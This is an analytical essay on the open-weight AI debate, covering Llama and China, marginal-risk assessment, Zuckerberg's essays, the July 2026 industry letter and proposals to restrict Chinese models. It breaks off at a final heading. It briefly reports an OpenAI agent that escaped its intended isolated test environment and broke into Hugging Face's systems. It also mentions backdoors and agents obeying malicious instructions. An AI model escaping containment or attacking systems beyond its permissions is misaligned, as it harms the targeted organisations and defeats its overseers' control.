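Fears about Llama's effect on Chinese companies do not depend on whether ChatBIT was any good. When Llama 3.1 came out, Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, predicted that its largest effect would be to help America's rivals. He reasoned that most people who wanted a chatbot could get a better one from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the largest Llama would be useful mainly for building other models. Developers could fine-tune it, use it to generate training data, or distil it into a smaller, cheaper model, and those who were behind would gain the most from doing so.

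Mowshowitz did not oppose the release of Llama 3.1. He thought it would do more good than harm unless one cared a great deal about America's position relative to China, and that even then the effect was not yet large. He feared the precedent, because Meta seemed determined to keep publishing stronger models whatever the danger. He dismissed the claim that giving away American models would keep America ahead, arguing that nobody maintains Linux, the free operating system, to give the United States a lead in operating systems.

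Mowshowitz shows that Llama helps developers who are behind, but many of those are American start-ups, universities and companies in allied countries. The release would narrow China's gap with the leading American companies only if Chinese developers made good use of it, which Mowshowitz predicted but did not measure.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), made a much stronger claim. On 9 April 2025, she told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek (Wynn-Williams, 2025). In later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she added that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and would not have been possible without it. Meta said her claims were false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower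 Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025).

Her evidence for the claim about Llama is poor. She cites an Amazon guide to running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". DeepSeek made those by training existing Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1. The guide is evidence that DeepSeek used R1 to improve Llama, which is nearly the opposite of her claim. Wynn-Williams also left the company in 2017, about six years before the first LLaMA, so she had no inside knowledge of how Chinese companies used it.

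She was better placed to describe Meta's earlier dealings with China. She testified that from 2015 the company briefed the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other technologies, hoping to gain access to the Chinese market. She drew "a straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama, which Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) took to be a reference to ChatBIT. But the ChatBIT researchers could download Llama without any briefing. If Meta did help China in the way she described, keeping Llama's weights closed would not have prevented it.

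The case that Llama sped up Chinese developers therefore has to rest on what those developers actually built, not on her testimony.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Some opponents of release care less about any particular Chinese model than about the overall contest between the United States and China. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued this with another investor, Marc Andreessen, on X in March 2024. Khosla had been defending OpenAI against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Khosla replied. He thought AI was more serious for national security than the atomic bomb, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win.

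Both men had a financial interest in the answer. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019 (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*), and Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

Andreessen responded by taking the comparison literally. The Manhattan Project had strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. OpenAI, he wrote, had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that every night China was already downloading everything the American laboratories produced. If AI was like the bomb, the government would have to nationalise OpenAI at once. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, explains that Andreessen meant this ironically, since he did not want the government to intervene. Andreessen soon said that "AI isn't nukes, it's math" and called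 the whole chain of reasoning absurd.

This argument works well against somebody who wants closed weights but does not care whether spies can steal them. When pressed, Khosla said he did care, and he agreed that the government should help protect all of the most advanced AI and require companies to accept that protection. His position is therefore consistent, though expensive. The argument about maths is weaker, because the design of a nuclear weapon is mostly physics and engineering, and governments still keep it secret.

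A better objection is that the Manhattan Project produced a weapon for one customer. Keeping it secret did not deprive schools, hospitals or small businesses of anything they could have used. Most people use language models for peaceful purposes, so keeping the weights closed has drawbacks for civilians that keeping the bomb secret did not. Khosla would have to show that the military or economic advantage outweighs those drawbacks, which he cannot do by analogy.

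Zuckerberg used the risk of espionage as an argument for open release that July. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power whom Mowshowitz quotes, supported releasing Llama 3.1 but thought this was a bad reason to do it. He argued that publication gives the weights to everyone, including dangerous people who could never have stolen them, while a thief would keep them secret. He also thought theft was preventable, because weights run to hundreds of gigabytes and are easier to guard than code or ideas. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* called it a "non-sequitur" to give away a dangerous technology because an adversary might steal it.

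### How much of a lead a release could give away

Publishing a frontier model would give China only part of the American lead. Chinese companies would have the finished model, but they would lack the training data, most of the know-how, and the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people or to train its successor. If the next American model was much better and stayed closed, the United States would be ahead again as soon as that model was finished. "Overnight" fairly describes how fast China would get the published model's abilities, which could still matter a great deal if the model was very good at hacking or designing weapons.

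The Foundation for American Innovation's prediction that export controls would widen the gap has held up poorly. DeepSeek released R1 less than three months after the foundation made it. The best open-weight model is now Chinese, so publishing another American model at the level of Amazon's Ergo would give Chinese developers little that they do not already have at home, except perhaps in narrow areas where the American model is better.

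The argument is now strongest against publishing the weights of the best closed American models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Even Meta keeps its larger Muse Spark model closed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had trained its new open-weight Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark.

Others can also learn from a model's answers even if its weights are closed. The complaint used to be about downloads of Llama, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* objects that Chinese laboratories distil closed Western models in breach of their terms, and that the Chinese army and police use the results. Amodei has moved in a similar direction. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in a July statement he asked for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build strong open-weight models.

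## How open-weights advocates answer each argument

Mark Zuckerberg gave different answers to the arguments about small groups and hostile states in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Advocates still use most of those answers, although Zuckerberg has since revised some of them.

### The 2024 essay

Zuckerberg first argued that open models would cause less unintentional harm than closed ones because more people could examine them and fix problems, as happens with open-source software.

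On deliberate harm by individuals and small groups, he argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so what matters is whether a model can help someone do more harm than a quick Google search could. He had told Tristan Harris much the same in the Senate ten months earlier.

Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise harms they could not have looked up. But he wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. A police force, for example, could run thousands of copies of a model for every copy a criminal runs, and use them to look for attacks and repair weaknesses.

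On China, Time quotes him as saying that closed models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to keep it out. If American companies all kept their weights private, he expected that China and a few big companies would still have the leading models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He also thought closed development made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all.

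Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, welcomed the essay in Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*. He noted that a report commissioned by the US State Department had proposed making it a felony to publish a model like Llama 3.1. Now anyone could download one, and Ball doubted that anybody thought the world was more dangerous as a result. He said people who had wanted to ban such models were "looking, frankly, a bit silly", but conceded that the next generation of models might prove them right.

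Ball's point counts against anyone who predicted disaster from models of that strength, but not much against Dario Amodei, who told Congress in 2023 that the serious biological danger was two or three years away.

Ball also acknowledged that Meta had a commercial reason to give models away. Meta makes its money in other ways, so it benefits when rivals cannot charge much for their AI models. He saw no reason the policy could not be good for both Meta and the world.

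### Marginal risk in six steps

Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is an informal version of the marginal-risk argument. Five months before his essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had turned the idea into a six-step procedure adapted from computer security. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but the group also included Joelle Pineau of Meta and employees of GitHub and Hugging Face.

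Here is the procedure, applied to an untrained person who wants to use an open-weight language model to start a pandemic:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have. In this case it is one person with no training and little money, so the results would not apply to a state's weapons programme.
2. Establish the existing risk. This means asking how likely such an attack would be if there were no open-weight models. The record of past attacks is short and consists mostly of failures.
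3. List the existing defences. Companies that make genetic material can check their orders, governments can restrict raw materials, and many people are already immune to some older pathogens.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst compares people using the open-weight model with people using something else, such as a search engine or a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds nothing, but one that helps a beginner get past a failed experiment might add a lot.
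5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Governments could require suppliers to check every order, for example, or pay for faster vaccine development.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The result might depend on how quickly models improve, or on whether attackers notice what the models can do.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The biology study, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, examined whether publishing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. It identified the threat clearly and covered some existing defences, but did not address the other four steps. In particular, it did not compare the model with the internet or assess how easily someone could get around a closed model's safeguards.

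Assessing marginal risk does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused a lot of harm of this kind.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. This is easy to forget in arguments about marginal risk, where "nobody has shown an added risk" soon becomes "there is no added risk". They accept that their framework cannot be used to weigh risks against benefits and does not cover unforeseen dangers. It also offers no guidance on what a company should do while the evidence is missing. Zuckerberg is inclined to publish in that situation, while Amodei wants testing first.

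### Compared with what?

The result also depends heavily on the comparison in step four. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

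The release of gpt-oss-120b probably added very little risk compared with the Chinese models that anyone could already download. It could have added much more compared with a search engine, if the test reflects what people can do in a laboratory. How much it added compared with OpenAI's closed model depends on how often users get past the closed model's safeguards.

Comparing each release with the previous one can also hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose every new open-weight model raises an amateur's chance of success by 10% over the one before. Each company could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. A single company is right to compare its model with existing ones, because it cannot withdraw what others have published, but a government writing a rule for all companies should also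 look at the total.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will do later, since other people may fine-tune it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models.

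### The letter of July 2026

The most widely supported defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. Meta also signed. Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology.

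The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because criminals can break into them or misuse them, and outsiders may be unable to see when they fail. If everybody depends on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people.

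The signatories never mention biological weapons or China. Their closest reference to China is a warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Anthropic, which did not sign, raised both authoritarian governments and biological attacks in its own statement three days later.

The advocates' argument applies to hacking much better than to either of the main objections to open weights. For example, they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a flaw in a web browser, which a company can repair after the first few attacks, but the first demonstrated harm from a contagious disease could be a pandemic.

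Open-weights advocates have a good example to support their answer to the argument about hacking. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff had to work out from their logs what the attacker had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the logs to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. SC Media reported that Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

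Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that the attacker was an OpenAI agent that should have been in an isolated test environment. The agent ran on a closed model, and an open-weight model helped to deal with the attack.

Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has a stake in the lesson it draws, but its account is specific and shows that safeguards can get in defenders' way. The account is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because a closed developer could check who the defenders are and relax its safeguards for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered powerful models to selected defenders. But vetting takes time, and Hugging Face needed help immediately. Even if vetted, it would have had to send its data to another company.

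### Zuckerberg's caution and return

A year after the Llama 3.1 essay, Zuckerberg sounded less sure about open release. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

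It was not a complete reversal, since Zuckerberg had told the Senate forum in 2023 that Meta would reconsider open release as its models approached superintelligence, and had said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in abilities might make release unsafe. None of these statements specified which abilities would lead Meta to keep a model closed.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, first in a Wall Street Journal article, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised, and then on 10 August in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). Meta also promised to publish a version of its larger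 Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

Zuckerberg writes much more about who controls AI in the new essay. In 2024, he had used the balance of power mainly to explain how large institutions would restrain small attackers. In 2026, he made it the foundation of AI safety in general. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argued, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems and everybody would be more secure. He considers the most dangerous course to be for a leading laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself. He told Axios, for *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that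 centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

Zuckerberg's answer on China has also changed. In the 2026 essay, he drops the subject of espionage and argues that companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and any policy that delays American releases by a month could put American leadership at risk. He supports continued export controls on chips.

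This is hard to reconcile with publishing the best American weights, because if two months matter so much, a company that publishes its best model the day it is ready gives its rivals something valuable. Zuckerberg partly addresses this by proposing that laboratories share unfinished models with the US government, so that officials can strengthen important systems before the public gets access. He also allows that a laboratory with a lead of more than a few months might sometimes do better to take its time, but he does not say whether such a laboratory should publish its weights.

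He did propose one check on himself. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. The essay does not give the criteria.

### Who checks whom?

The comparison with lawyers does not apply to pandemics, because a court case has two sides with opposite interests and a judge to decide between them, and a pandemic has neither. If one person releases a virus, giving their neighbours equally capable AI assistants does not stop it from spreading. Wide access also increases the number of people who might try. If a billion people had a model that could help with such an attack, and one in ten million wanted to use it that way, there would be 100 potential attackers. Those numbers are invented, but anyone making the balance-of-power argument has to give some reason to think that the other 999,999,900 people could stop them.

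Zuckerberg's argument against a monopoly on AI is stronger. A company or government that alone controlled very powerful AI could do great harm, and people who want closed weights should count that risk against their policy. But spreading power does not always require publishing weights. Zuckerberg plans to reach billions of people mostly through a free service that Meta runs. Advocates of open weights can reply that a company may refuse or withdraw a service, as happened to Hugging Face at a bad time.

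Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, made a more basic objection to the 2024 version. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," he told Time. He expected the most authoritarian states to adapt models like Llama to "perpetuate their power and commit injustices".

This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg because his two answers rely on different ideas of a large actor. In his answer about terrorists, he finds it reassuring that whoever has the most computing power wins. But China also has a lot of computing power, so by the same reasoning its police should be able to overpower dissidents and its hackers should have the advantage over smaller countries. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, also pointed out that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and little money. Their governments may not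 have the computing power to check anyone.

Some advocates reply that closing Llama would not protect people from China's police, who can use Chinese models. This reply has become stronger as those models have improved. It applies even to authoritarian governments without an AI industry, since they can download Chinese models too. But it supports only the claim that another American release would add little, not the claim that large actors will behave well.

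In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals over institutions, but he also says that the defenders who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources than those actors. Those defenders are mainly the police and the military. The essay does not resolve this conflict. A government strong enough to stop every well-equipped terrorist would also be strong enough to oppress people, and publishing weights does not remove that problem.

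### Where the theft and public-information replies work

Zuckerberg's point about espionage is plausible for China but, as Lennart Heim noted, it does not help with terrorists. In a RAND report on the theft of model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers by their resources and set out five levels of security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. At level one, a developer can defend itself only against amateurs. As a speaker explained in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, level three is for defending against organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level five is for a company that is a priority target of a state.

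According to a later RAND report, the measures at the lower levels are close to good industry practice, and most leading developers might already be taking them. The terrorists that opponents of release worry about would therefore probably fail to steal weights from a well-run company.

Somebody could accept everything Zuckerberg said about Chinese spies and still want to withhold a model that would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands. The main exception would be if China stole the weights and then published them or lost control of them, because terrorists could then get the model.

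Even for China, the reply is weaker than it seems, because a theft might fail or take months, while publication is certain to give China the weights on the first day. On Zuckerberg's own view in 2026, a two-month delay would be worth a lot.

Advocates also reply that the information is already public. This works fairly well for a terrorist's first steps, such as finding out which diseases are dangerous and what scientists have published about them, because withholding a model that only repeats this information achieves little. But as in the exchange with Harris, the reply does not cover a model that can diagnose a beginner's mistakes.

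The argument that a model's training data was already public hardly applies to a state. Chinese engineers can read the same internet text that Meta's engineers used to train Llama, but downloading the model also spares them the computing needed to turn that text into a strong model. Whether the data was public therefore has little bearing on how useful the finished model would be to an army or a rival company. Meta's reply on ChatBIT, that China had good models of its own, at least addresses that usefulness.

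### Does cyber defence carry over to biology?

The case for giving defenders the same models as attackers is strongest in computer security, and it relies on features of software that biology mostly lacks.

Attackers and defenders are often looking for the same flaw in a program, so a model that helps attackers find it can also help defenders, who can then write a fix and send it to every affected computer. This is part of why Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

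Knowing how to make a virus is not enough to work out how to cure the disease it causes. Publishing weights could speed up the design of a treatment, but most of the delay that worries Amodei would remain.

The people who defend against attacks also differ between software and biology. Unpaid volunteers maintain much of the world's software, and many would never apply to a company's programme for trusted users. Zuckerberg makes a good point that giving ordinary people security tools protects the "long tail" of systems that no expert looks at. Most people who develop vaccines work for companies, universities or public laboratories, which an AI company could identify and give fuller access to a closed model. Open weights would still help some of them, such as researchers with confidential patient data or those in countries where the closed service is unavailable, but the benefit to defence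 is probably smaller than in software.

Zuckerberg seems to recognise some of this, because he addresses biology separately in his 2026 essay. He recommends limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster. Both proposals are sensible and would help whether or not anyone published another model. Amodei also supports controls on genetic material.

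Zuckerberg is less convincing about how likely an attack is. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He admits there are few precedents and calls for humility. But the record comes from a time when most people had no expert to guide them, so it is reassuring only if would-be attackers lacked motive and not just skill.

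Zuckerberg says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples appear. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explains how this would work for a harm people cannot learn from and correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic.

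## China as a reason to release American models

When the best open-weight models were American, people mostly cited worry about China as a reason to keep American weights private. Now that the best ones are Chinese, some also cite it as a reason to publish American weights. They argue that developers around the world build on whichever good model is free, and that the United States gains influence and security if that model is American.

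The argument is older than the Chinese lead. Zuckerberg had long said that building new products on an American model was key to keeping the United States ahead of China, according to The Japan Times. Opponents could reply that Llama gave Chinese engineers a model they could not easily have built. DeepSeek weakened that reply in January 2025. It also strengthened the case for release, because people now had a free foreign model to use if no American one was as good.

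### How Chinese models took the lead

Chinese open-weight models became better than American ones before they became more popular. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese model passed the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads about seven months later. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

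By other measures, the Chinese share grew even faster. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, gives a lower figure for AI use as a whole. Its *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Chinese models at 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% a year later.

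Downloads are a rough measure of influence. An automated software test that downloads a model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that serves a million customers from a single download adds only one. Small models also dominate the totals. In February 2026, six small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 had about as many downloads as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot, Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Among larger American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a benchmark for models of their size.

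### Why it might matter whose model people build on

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made the case for American open models in August 2025, when he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he writes that researchers need weights they can modify. They choose the best ones available, as do many businesses. The company that made those weights then gains attention and what Lambert calls "subtle soft power". For example, researchers were excited about a training method that rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, and they had done most of this work on Qwen.

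Lambert thought the United States was about to lose its lead in AI research as a whole, because its best laboratories had stopped sharing their work while Chinese ones had started. He also mentioned worries about hidden backdoors, insecure code and censored answers in Chinese models, and compared the models' low prices to China's history of selling subsidised exports below cost. He estimated that China had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, while the United States was relying on Meta. He called for at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more of the best AI chips.

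The White House had used similar reasoning two weeks earlier in its AI Action Plan, which is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It calls for America to have leading open models "founded on American values". Its practical measures were mild, such as making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. It left the decision to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

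Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration were still concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

The claim about influence is plausible for research, where people can see which models scientists use. Lasting influence is harder to show. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter peaked at 37% in January 2025, but a year later Meta had dropped out of the monthly top ten. If developers could drop Llama that quickly, they could probably drop Qwen too. People who fine-tune models seem more loyal, since Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new adaptations despite few new releases. This suggests that one impressive American model would not win much lasting influence, and that the United States would need a steady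 supply of them. Lambert is asking for this, but he has a stake in it because his company, Interconnects AI, studies open models and signed the industry letter of July 2026.

Depending on a published model is also less risky than depending on a service. Beijing cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server. But it could stop Alibaba from publishing the next version, and businesses that had built products around Qwen would then have to switch models or fall behind. This is a realistic worry. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

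### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model's early rankings were third on one general index, second on another and first in a web page-building contest. Moonshot said that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Kimi K3 was much cheaper than its American competitors, and the announcement rattled investors.

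American officials had been considering action against Chinese models for at least a year. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before exporting to a listed firm.
- The same department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
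- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had killed all four. By the summer of 2026 some of those officials had left, and the national security hawks had grown louder. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

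A few days after the Axios article, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Uren thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies.

The technology industry responded on 24 July with the open letter that Microsoft organised. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The letter was published a week after Kimi K3's release (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). It had 25 signatories at launch (Rigsby, *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*). PPC Land put the number at 77 a few days later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270.

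Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei published his own statement on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and increase competition, but disputed their claims about safety.

Amodei also explained why banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address either of his fears. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He wrote in Anthropic's statement that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security services. His second fear is misuse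 by criminals and terrorists, and "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Both points seem right, though a ban could still reduce dependence on Chinese models, a different goal that Amodei did not discuss.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that senior administration officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration soon backed away from these measures and turned to making American models more competitive.

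### Accusations of self-interest

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Both companies were planning to go public, and cheap rivals would make their shares less attractive.

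OpenAI signed the letter anyway. It publishes some open-weight models, and a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company has not explained how that framework would work. Anthropic has been more explicit. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had "never been my goal".

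The companies on the other side also had money at stake. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that it may need that business more as OpenAI and Anthropic try to rely less on its chips. Replit, a start-up that signed the letter, builds its service on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. DoorDash, another signatory, sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Forlini suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep the government from deciding which models a company may offer. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about that, because export controls had forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks in June.

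Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. That is probably a fair description of the lobbying, but it doesn't help a government decide which policy is better, since nearly every company that has taken a position would profit from the policy it supports. Arguments that go against a company's interest deserve a little more weight, and Amodei's rejection of a ban is one. It is only modest evidence of good faith, because he also wants a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt many of the same competitors.

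### Discouraging the use of Chinese models

Some China hawks worry more about the models Americans use than about the ones Americans publish. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, makes their case in *Red Lines*, a June 2026 CNAS report, and in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article written after Kimi K3 came out.

Remler accepts that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps data from flowing to China and stops anyone in Beijing from tampering with the service. But the model keeps whatever its developer trained into it. Government testers found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and that this tendency grows with every new model. They also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The security firm CrowdStrike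 found that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the party considers sensitive.

These findings are a good reason not to let R1 write code for a power station. They are less informative about newer models from other companies. A business that uses Qwen to answer questions about holiday bookings may also not care what the model says about Taiwan. Remler replies that code written for a start-up could later end up with a defence contractor, so an ordinary use can become a critical one.

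He still opposes an outright ban, because it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to allies. He proposes instead that the Commerce Department test each advanced Chinese model and publish the results, ideally within 72 hours of release. Its standards agency would then work with American developers to define a trustworthy model, with measurable limits on faults such as backdoors and obedience to hidden instructions. The standards would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies and government buyers could write them into contracts.

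The government would impose restrictions only after that. The Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American firms from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. Remler cites two precedents. In 2024 the department banned antivirus software from one Russian company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it restricted a whole category of technology, internet-connected vehicles from China and Russia. For AI, the test results would determine which models, developers and uses a rule covered.

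Start-ups object mainly on grounds of cost. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome downward pressure on prices. Catasta was not responding to Remler, but a rule against hosting would hurt many start-ups almost as much as a ban, since few could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Uren adds that Chinese models fill a gap for defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

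Restrictions on Chinese open models would disrupt companies much less if good American ones were available. A government that wants companies to stop using Qwen therefore has a reason to want models like Amazon's Ergo released. If it restricted both Chinese and American open models, many start-ups would be left with a few closed services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the outcome Sacks warned about.

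### What Washington has decided since

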